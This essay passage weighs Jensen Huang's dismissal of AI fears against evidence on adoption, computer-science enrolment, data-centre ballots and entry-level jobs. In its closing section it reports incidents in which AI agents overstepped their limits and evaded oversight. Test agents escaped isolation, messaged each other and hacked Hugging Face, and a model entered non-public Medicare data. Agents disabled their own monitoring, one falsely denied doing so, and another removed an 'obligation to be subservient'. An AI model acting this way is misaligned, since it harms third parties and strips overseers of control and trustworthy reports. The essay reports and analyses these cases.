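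Fear of job loss plays some part. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, reports that workers in the same survey also cited a fear of being replaced, though she gives no percentage. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier.

But this fear can push people toward using AI as well as away from it. In Gallup's August figures, daily use was highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and no other industry was above 17%. Amodei's forecast covers the kind of desk jobs found in these three industries, so the workers with the most reason to be frightened by it are using AI the most. The kind of work they do explains much of that, but some may also have taken Huang's advice and learned to use AI.

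Managers seem to affect AI use more than any forecast does. Among employees with access to AI, 78% of those who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. The gap was similar between employees whose AI tools fit well with existing systems and the rest (88% against 55%). Enthusiastic users may rate their managers and tools more favorably, so these gaps may exaggerate the effect. Still, a company that wants its staff to use AI would probably gain more from supportive managers and well-integrated tools than from more optimistic forecasts by Dario Amodei.

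Outside work, about half of American adults never use a chatbot. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February. Among non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave privacy and 45% gave doubts about accuracy. Pew offered only five possible reasons, and neither job loss nor catastrophe was among them. The survey therefore didn't measure how many people avoid chatbots because of those fears, and some who do may have chosen lack of interest instead.

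The ages of non-users suggest that dread of AI is not the main thing keeping people away from it. Pew found that 77% of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. Young adults use AI the most, even though their opinion of it soured more than any other age group's in Gallup's May 2026 polling.

This evidence suggests that fear of catastrophe probably doesn't slow adoption and that fear of job loss slows it only modestly, while habit, privacy concerns and doubts about usefulness account for most of the reluctance. To measure the effect of warnings directly, researchers could show one to a random half of a company's staff and count how often each half used the company's AI tools over the following month. Huang's customers hold those usage records, so someone in the industry could run the test cheaply.

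### Students and software engineering

The second harm Huang describes looks more serious, because students are leaving computer science. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges in the autumn of 2026, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level. Total enrolment rose by 0.2%, and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%. The centre will revise these estimates in January.

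The number of computer science majors has dropped sharply at some colleges. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the number of undergraduates in the subject at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose every year from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 seniors majoring in computer science and 34 juniors. Students there have to choose a major by the end of their second year, so the junior class is unlikely to catch up.

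Fear of catastrophe does not explain Tennessee's enrolment figures well. Enrolment kept rising until the autumn of 2024, even though the statement on extinction came out in 2023. It fell in 2025, the year Amodei made his forecast about entry-level jobs. But first jobs in software had also become harder to find, and students might easily have noticed that without reading about Amodei.

The state of the job market is disputed. Huang says the country needs more software engineers than ever, and Ma backed him in May with data from the hiring site Indeed showing rising demand. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), an Associated Press story from August, reports that postings for software developers had dropped and that hiring of beginners had slowed. Both accounts could be right if postings have begun to recover from a low point, or if companies want experienced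 engineers rather than new ones. Lichtenberg notes that unemployment is now higher among young tech workers than among tech workers in general, which supports the second explanation, and the market for beginners is the one that matters most to students choosing a degree.

Part of the decline may also be the end of a fashion. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes Damia Sargent, who was a high-school senior in 2022 when she received a brochure from a college she had never heard of, a computer-science school in Salt Lake City. She enrolled several months later. Colleges were recruiting hard for a subject that seemed to guarantee a good salary, and some of the students they attracted would probably have chosen something else in an ordinary year.

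Enrolment records don't show why anyone chose a subject. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) attributes the year's changes to the cost of college, limits on federal loans for graduate students and uncertainty about AI in technical fields. The loan limits can't explain the fall among undergraduates. The uncertainty about AI could come from a chief executive's forecast or from having an older brother with a computing degree who can't find work.

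Enrolment data could help show whether students are reacting to Amodei's forecast or to the job market. His forecast covered all kinds of entry-level office work, including finance, law and consulting. If students were acting on it, they should be leaving business and economics as well as computing, and leaving fastest where the forecast got the most attention. If they were reacting to the job market, enrolment in each subject should follow entry-level job postings in that field, regardless of what Amodei said. Colleges could also ask applicants what put them off a subject.

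Some students who avoid computer science still want to study AI, which they would not do if the technology terrified them. The Associated Press story describes professors who are busier than ever because students from other departments want to learn about it. Faith Maeba, a psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University, added a minor in AI after looking into graduate programmes on workplace behaviour. "It's giving me an edge and standing out," she said. At Northwestern University, the number of new computer-science majors has started to shrink, but the department is trying to hire three more professors to teach students in other majors.

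Even so, Huang could turn out to be right about a shortage. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), by the economist Richard Freeman, explains how one can arise. Students choose engineering when starting salaries are high and avoid it when they are low, but they take about four years to graduate. By then the market may have changed, so a shortage leads to a surplus, which leads to the next shortage. Most students who started college in the autumn of 2026 will look for work in 2030. If they avoided software because hiring was weak in 2026 and demand then recovers, employers will have too few engineers to hire, as Huang fears. In Freeman's model, this can happen without frightening forecasts, although a forecast that students believed would make the shortage worse.

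### Laws, ballots and data centres

The third harm Huang attributes to fear is bad policy, such as rules that suffocate start-ups. The state laws don't fit that description. New York's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up. Illinois requires outside audits, which Huang supports.

Voters have been much harder on the industry than legislators have been. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Everywhere else, voters either banned construction or halted planned projects, Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Across all the measures,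 77% of voters voted against the data centres.

That percentage covers only the places that voted, which are not typical. Citizens' initiatives produced more than half of the measures, so the question tended to reach the ballot where opponents had already organised. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) reports that the movement was strongest in Ohio. Even so, losing all but one of 41 votes is a real obstacle for an industry that needs sites for its data centres, and it is the clearest case of the public obstructing AI.

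Opponents mostly complained about the local effects of data centres. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney also describes anger about air pollution and water depletion, and traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also reports concerns about land use, local control and the economic effects of AI.

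In Texas the argument was about fairness. The state exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of $3.3 billion, and James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the exemption. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser in El Paso who said rural voters understood that the officials closing their schools for lack of money were "also giving billions to data centers".

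Extinction doesn't appear in these accounts, and jobs appear only if Betz's "economic impact" includes them. The accounts don't fit well with Huang's argument that science fiction is distorting policy, because a person can agree with him about AI and still not want a higher electricity bill. If the voters are right about their bills and their water, they were weighing real drawbacks against whatever the data centre offered their town. The companies could change that trade-off by paying for their own power supply or giving up the tax breaks.

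Huang's one good reply is that people put up with noise, pollution and higher bills more readily for something they value, and many Americans now expect AI to do more harm than good. Someone who thinks a data centre will train the AI that takes her daughter's job has less reason to tolerate it, even if she tells an organiser that she objects to its water use. The reasons people give campaigners and reporters therefore can't rule out that fear of AI adds to their opposition.

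A survey experiment could test whether people's views on AI affect their opposition to data centres. Researchers would describe the same building to different voters as an AI data centre, a data centre for streaming films or a factory, with identical figures for power, water, tax and jobs. If voters objected equally to all three, their views on AI would explain little of the opposition. If more voters objected to the AI data centre, the researchers could ask those voters whether they were worried about job losses, catastrophe or something else.

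## Are the forecasts of mass job loss nonsense?

Huang and Amodei have argued about jobs since 2025, but the forecast Huang called nonsense in July 2026 is not the one Amodei made. Evidence that disproves one forecast may not affect the other.

### The wording of Amodei's forecast

In May 2025 Axios reported that Amodei said AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. Counted from the interview, that is May 2026 to May 2030.

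The sentence is Axios' paraphrase. Amodei himself described a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Axios presented this as one very possible scenario, and he attached no probability to it. "Entry-level" is a loose term, so in 2030 two economists with the same data could disagree about whether half of those jobs had disappeared. The unemployment figure is much easier to check, because the government publishes the rate every month.

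Axios also reported that Amodei and others expected companies to stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace existing staff with AI. If that order is right, the early signs would appear in hiring, and mass layoffs would come last.

*Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how Amodei's descriptions of the future of work have changed since then. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. In May he sounded more hopeful. In June he said that significant, enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

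Amodei's hopeful forecast rested on the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. If AI does 90% of a job, Amodei said, people will do the remaining 10%, which will grow to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei qualified this almost immediately, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that the strain could bring "this big disruption".

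*Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported at the end of July that Amodei had walked back his prediction. That fairly describes what he said in May but not what he said in June. None of these later remarks replaced the numbers from 2025, so those are still the ones to test.

### Half of which jobs?

In July, Huang rejected the idea that half of all American jobs would disappear. American employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls, so that would be a loss of 80 million jobs. Amodei's worst figure, 20% unemployment, would put about 27 million more people out of work than in June 2026, when the rate was 4.2%. The loss Huang dismissed was roughly three times as large as that.

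Huang can therefore be entirely right about the broader claim without refuting Amodei's narrower forecast. He knew about that forecast, which he had called "ridiculous" that spring, and may have been speaking loosely to Allen. But people who heard him dismiss the broader claim could easily have thought he had refuted Amodei's forecast too.

At the Computex trade show in Taipei, he denied that AI reduces employment at all, a much harder position to defend than the one he took in July. IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Job-Loss Fears 'Complete Nonsense'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "People talk about AI reducing jobs. Complete nonsense."

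Amodei's forecast is extreme by historical standards even in its correct form. Goldman Sachs economists studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit hardest, including proofreaders, travel agents, telephone operators and bank tellers. On average, these occupations lost about 25% of their jobs in five years, according to 赵's report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*. Photo processors lost the most, nearly 60%, as digital cameras spread. For Amodei to be right, junior jobs in law, finance, consulting and technology would together have to shrink twice as fast as the average occupation on the list. Photo processing, a small trade, did shrink that fast, but nothing on the list resembles such a loss across all those fields at once.

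### Tasks, jobs and radiologists

Huang is optimistic mainly because he thinks a job is more than the tasks in it. "The job of a person has a purpose, and that purpose has many tasks," he told an audience of start-up founders in July. He accepts that this argument doesn't apply to everyone. Fortune reported that he said on Joe Rogan's podcast, "If your job is just to chop vegetables, Cuisinart's gonna replace you."

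Radiology is Huang's standard example because Hinton advised in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists, expecting deep learning (the method behind today's AI) to outperform them within five years. Hinton later told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* which found that the number of practising radiologists grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022. A second study in the journal projects further growth of 25.7% to 40.3% by 2055, depending on how many training places hospitals offer.

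The first study's data begin six years before Hinton's forecast, so some of the growth came before it. Still, the five years he gave ended in 2021, and the profession had not collapsed. Huang attributes this to the long queue of patients. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies doctors' employment, expects them to spend more time on these other tasks if AI takes over the scans.

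The example is good evidence that it would have been a mistake to stop training radiologists in 2016. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s, because a profession can survive software that helps with scans and still shrink if software reads nearly all of them without help.

The radiology example is also a poor guide to entry-level jobs, because a radiologist has trained for more than a decade and has many other duties to fall back on. A first-year associate at a law firm may spend most of the week reviewing documents, and if AI reviews them, much less of the job is left. Lichtenberg makes this point about the Jevons paradox, arguing that legal services may become cheaper and more popular, which would benefit a firm's partners while its newest lawyers lose their work. Huang's distinction between task and job applies best to experienced people, but Amodei was talking about beginners.

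### How much demand has to grow

Whether a profession shrinks depends on how much work AI saves and how much more work customers then want. Suppose that a task takes up a share s of a radiologist's time, and that AI removes a fraction r of the time spent on it. Each patient then needs 1 − s × r of the former time. To keep the same number of radiologists busy, the number of patients has to be multiplied by

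1 / (1 − s × r)

If reading scans takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves that, each patient needs 80% of the former time, and employment holds steady if demand grows by 25%. If the task takes 80% of the time and AI removes nine-tenths of that, each patient needs only 28% of the former time, and demand has to rise to about 3.6 times its former level to keep employment steady. The last row of the table applies the same calculation to Amodei's remark about automating 90% of a job.

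| Share of time the task takes | Time AI removes from it | Time still needed per patient or client | Demand must be multiplied by | Yearly growth needed to get there in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Half | 80% | 1.25 | 4.6% |
| 80% | Nine-tenths | 28% | 3.6 | 29% |
| 90% | All of it | 10% | 10 | 58% |

A hospital with a waiting list could plausibly find 25% more patients, but it is unlikely to find 3.6 times as many in five years, or to get insurers to pay for them. Huang's radiology story is persuasive because it belongs in the first row, but he applies its lesson to jobs that may belong in the second or third.

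This calculation leaves out any new work that AI creates. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compares work to a sandwich in which the meat, the core of the job, shrinks while the bun, the checking and supervising, grows. If checking the software's readings took up 12% of a radiologist's original working time in the second case, each patient would need 40% of the former time and demand would have to grow 2.5-fold. That is still a large increase, but smaller than if checking took no time.

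Huang more or less accepted this reasoning in July 2025. He told Axios that Amodei's warning would be "absolutely correct" if the world had no new ideas and needed no more work than it was already getting. But he thinks history shows that people always find more to do. Amodei's remarks in May 2026 suggest that he partly agrees, but worries that AI will save time faster than customers can think of new things to buy. If demand takes 20 years to grow 3.6-fold and AI saves the time in five, Huang may be right in the long run, but many people could lose their jobs before demand catches up.

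### Huang's three figures

According to The Next Web, Huang told Allen as evidence that the number of radiologists was up by about 20%, paralegals by about 10%, and manufacturing jobs by about 50% "in recent years" (the site's paraphrase). The site gives no source for any of these figures and no starting year for the first two.

The radiology figure is possible but higher than the published one. If the profession grew by 12% from 2010 to 2022, it would have needed to grow another 7% by 2026 to reach 20%, about twice its earlier pace. Official statistics can't easily confirm or rule out that growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the United States had 31,960 employed radiologists in May 2023, with a relative standard error of 5.2%, so the true number was probably between 28,700 and 35,200. With that much uncertainty, a real rise of several percent could go undetected. The survey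 also excludes self-employed people, including many doctors who are partners in their practices.

A 10% rise in paralegals is plausible, but no one can check it without a starting year. The figure also covers paralegals of every age, so even if it is right, a law firm that keeps its experienced paralegals and stops hiring beginners could report a rising total for some time.

The manufacturing figure is wrong if Huang meant American manufacturing as a whole. Axios' *Nvidia CEO* (2026) notes that total manufacturing employment is still below its post-pandemic peak, although data centres have increased demand in some parts of the sector. Factories cut only about a tenth of their jobs in the worst months of 2020, so growth is nowhere near 50% from any recent starting point. He may have meant a narrower group of suppliers. In any case, jobs making data-centre equipment are weak evidence of what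 AI does to the people who use it, which is what Amodei's forecast concerns.

### Young workers

The most detailed evidence on beginners comes from Stanford. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies with more than 26 million American workers. They followed one set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared people of the same age across the groups.

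Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

A year earlier the gap was 15%. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but the researchers calculated those differently, by adjusting for changes at each firm. Comparing the old 13% with the new 19% would exaggerate how fast the gap has grown.

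Employers opened the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, which is how Amodei and others told Axios the losses would begin. Base pay has hardly changed. The decline is steepest in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new results, suggests a reason: language models are good at written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at knowledge gained through years of practice.

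Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed higher interest rates, while others blamed overhiring at technology companies or distortions left by remote work and the pandemic. These explanations have become less convincing over time. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

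Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves raise other doubts that are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's records, which overrepresent big firms, than in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. AI probably explains part of the 19%, since interest rates would be unlikely to produce the same pattern by age and type of use, but nobody can yet say how much.

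A second study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), used the government's monthly household survey to examine unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

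Both studies could be right. A computing graduate who can't find a programming job and manages a shop instead is missing from the programmers in ADP's records but counts as employed in the household survey. That graduate is worse off, perhaps by a good deal of future pay, without adding to unemployment. The household survey also covers far fewer people than ADP's records, so it could miss a small effect. Recent graduates are having a hard time, with unemployment of 5.6% in early 2026 according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But if AI were already eliminating entry-level work on the scale Amodei described, Fairlie and Wu should have seen it.

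The Stanford gap is also some way short of the half that Amodei forecast. It grew by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030. The gap measures how far young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind other young workers, so the loss of jobs would be smaller than that. Amodei's forecast would come true only if the trend sped up considerably, which could happen because the models are improving quickly.

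### Employment as a whole

Nobody has found mass job loss in total employment. In the ADP sample, employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But growth in highly exposed occupations has almost stopped. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in these occupations rose by 0.1% in the year to July, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed.

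The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studies AI's effect on jobs by looking at the share of workers in each occupation. Its researchers explain in a commentary for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most at risk should be losing workers. They found broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shares were changing much as they had when the personal computer arrived in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). A newer Yale analysis, dated 14 October 2026, also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

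The Yale measure is better suited to detecting whether whole occupations are disappearing than to testing Amodei's forecast, because a company that replaces two junior programmers with two senior ones hasn't changed its occupational mix.

Some of the evidence against Amodei's forecast comes from his own company. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers whose jobs contain few. He did see weaker hiring of young people in roles exposed to AI. He does not expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now." If McCrory is right, the 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei forecast would have to come in the last three years of the forecast period.

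Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies announced and attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Lichtenberg reported on 4 December. That is about 5,000 a month in a country where employers lay off around 1.6 million people a month. Announced cuts blamed on AI also fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts.

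Alongside its first number, Goldman estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022 compared with the normal trend in construction. The difference between the two numbers doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the first leaves out hiring freezes and the second is an estimate of how far employment has departed from a trend. The construction work also ends when the building is finished, and an unemployed graphic designer is unlikely to have the skills to do it.

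The bank's estimate of the net effect is a better guide. In June it put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects most. If that continued for four years, it would total roughly 530,000 jobs, or a third of one percent of American jobs.

The effect appears to be growing. In October Goldman's economists found that industries using more AI had higher unemployment, but the link with slower job growth was not statistically significant. By December they were reporting both weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment in those industries, and called the relationship significant. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Goldman's Sarah Dong, who wrote that AI's impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months". Total payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. One bad month can have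 many causes, though, and AI investment was supporting employment in November because data-centre contractors were still hiring.

### What the missing layoffs show

Amodei's forecast had not come true by May 2026, the earliest date it allowed. Unemployment was far below 10% that month, and most entry-level office jobs still existed. As of December 2026, the forecast period had about three and a half years left.

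The rest of the forecast has weakened less than it may seem. Suppose someone gave it a 50% chance in May 2025 and thought it equally likely to come true in any month of the four-year period. After six months without a collapse, they should lower that chance only to about 47%. But half of all entry-level office jobs would not vanish in a single month. A large decline should be visible well beforehand, and the decline so far is small, so the estimate should fall below 47%.

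How much more depends on whether companies replace workers gradually or wait for a recession. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, found that companies have usually waited. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. If AI follows the same pattern, a healthy economy in 2026 would have few AI layoffs whether or not a wave of them was coming.

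In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. Employers were hiring slowly but laying off few people. Goldman expected this to last about another year and AI to have a larger effect after that.

Richard Hanania, a political writer, attributes the calm to managers keeping people they don't strictly need, partly to have someone to share the blame when things go wrong. He thinks such habits limit how far any technology can cut staff. He may be right about managers, but they presumably had the same habits in 2001 and 2008, and routine jobs disappeared anyway.

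Goldman's history gives one reason to doubt that jobs exposed to AI are starting the kind of decline earlier technologies caused. The 25 occupations hit hardest by those technologies shrank mostly because workers left or lost their jobs, rather than because hiring fell. The yearly rate of departures rose in 19 of the occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Among young workers in exposed jobs today, hiring has fallen and departures have changed little. Either AI has not yet begun to do what those earlier technologies did, or something else explains much of the weak hiring.

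Briggs's own forecast falls between Huang's and Amodei's. He assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. In the past, each 1% gain from new technology displaced up to 0.6% of workers from their jobs, so a 15% gain would displace up to 9%, or about 15 million people, over roughly a decade. Most would find other work. Each 1% gain also appears to have raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for about two years. If the entire 15% gain arrived at once, unemployment would rise from 4.2% to about 9% or 10%, which barely reaches the low end of Amodei's range. If the gain were spread over ten years, unemployment would stay far below that.

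These sums depend on AI affecting jobs as earlier technologies did, which Amodei doubts. If AI can soon do nearly everything a junior employee does, and can learn the next job as fast as the person it displaced, what happened to photo processors and typists is a poor guide. McCrory accepts that something like this could happen if AI begins to automate innovation itself, though he doesn't expect it soon. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on a break with the past. He has good reasons to consider one possible, but labour-market data can't yet confirm it.

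"Nonsense" is a fair word for the forecast that half of all American jobs will disappear, at least by 2030. It is too strong for the forecast about entry-level workers, because the number of young people in the most exposed occupations has already fallen by a tenth. A recession before May 2030 would be the best test of the two men's views. Unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in under two years during the financial crisis, so it could still reach Amodei's lower figure in time, and economists would then have to work out how much of the rise was due to AI. They would learn more from hiring after the recession. If companies hired junior staff again once business recovered, Huang would have been right about demand, but if they managed without them, he would have been wrong about the jobs that matter most in this dispute.

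## Is the talk of catastrophe science fiction?

Huang's phrase "science fiction" covers three claims. The most modest is that AI systems already act against their developers' intentions. A stronger claim is that these failures could become catastrophic as the systems grow more capable. The strongest is that human extinction is likely by a particular date.

Huang accepts the modest claim, and by September 2026 he was telling labs how to fix the problem. He flatly denies the boldest claim. He has said less about whether today's failures could grow into a catastrophe, but his faith in engineering implies that he expects people to fix them before that happens.

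### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each requiring a model to break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The models worked as agents, meaning they carried out long series of actions without a person directing each step. To find the limit of their abilities, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. It meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another.

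The agents got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they left messages for one another, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers. Hugging Face noticed the intruders and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, and it disclosed this the next day.

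The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, still told his staff to remember the breach as "the first true AI safety incident".

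OpenAI did tell its models to hack, but only to solve a set of exercises. It did not ask them to attack another company, and it calls their behaviour misaligned. Its explanation does not require malice. Training had sometimes rewarded models for reaching an answer in ways nobody intended, and the agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

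The attack didn't improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the correct answers, but they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test and kept going. Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated because the action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. That example is worrying because a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a group.

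Much of OpenAI's account supports Huang's view that these are engineering problems. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise other systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had not switched on its existing monitoring for the original test. If it had, the monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The incident also gives some support to Huang's argument for open models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the work, so it used an open-weight Chinese model.

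But engineering only helps if people use it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents communicating and reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' messages, and they decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A hundredfold improvement also leaves one in every hundred attempts, which could still be a lot at a company that runs many agents.

### The Medicare breach and other cases

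In June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into non-public parts of the government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached personal records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI's account does not confirm this, and investigators were still examining it in late September.

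Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken almost three months to tell his government, according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too. The breach did less direct harm than the Hugging Face incident, but it is harder to dismiss because nobody had asked this model to hack anything.

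OpenAI began publishing such cases under a new disclosure framework in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first batch, which included an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". By mid-October there were 19 published cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data, and that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

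A few days later OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), from ABC News, reports that the company thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The lack of an explanation is more serious than the number of cases, because engineers who don't know why a fault occurs can't be sure they have fixed it.

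Anthropic and Meta have had the same problem as OpenAI. Both said after the July attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. But published cases can't show how common such behaviour is or whether it is increasing. Companies choose what to disclose, and 19 cases could be a high rate or a tiny one, depending on how many millions of tasks the agents performed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, also warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

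Huang doesn't dispute any of this. In late September Nvidia released software to isolate agents and quarantine any that overstep their limits, and one of its vice-presidents said the software could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Huang said in the announcement that society would realise AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety", which implies that it isn't solved yet. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) also quotes him telling a G20 event that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm", not "hypothetical, theoretical harm". By that standard, agents that break out of tests have qualified for regulation since July.

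### From accidents to a catastrophe

For these accidents to become a catastrophe, agents would have to become much more capable, keep pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, get access to something that can do enormous harm, and resist people's attempts to stop them. The Hugging Face attack showed early forms of some of these conditions, but Hugging Face detected the agents and removed them from its systems within days.

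There is good evidence that AI capability is growing quickly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. If a safeguard takes two years to develop, models at the new pace will advance as far in that time as they once would have in four, so the safeguard will have to work on a much more capable system.

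The finding has limits. Well-specified tasks are those where it is easy to tell whether the model succeeded. Much of running a lab is harder to specify, and seizing control of one is harder still. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate. A doubling of speed is also far from the runaway self-improvement that some people fear. The finding suggests that Huang's reliance on engineers is riskier, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

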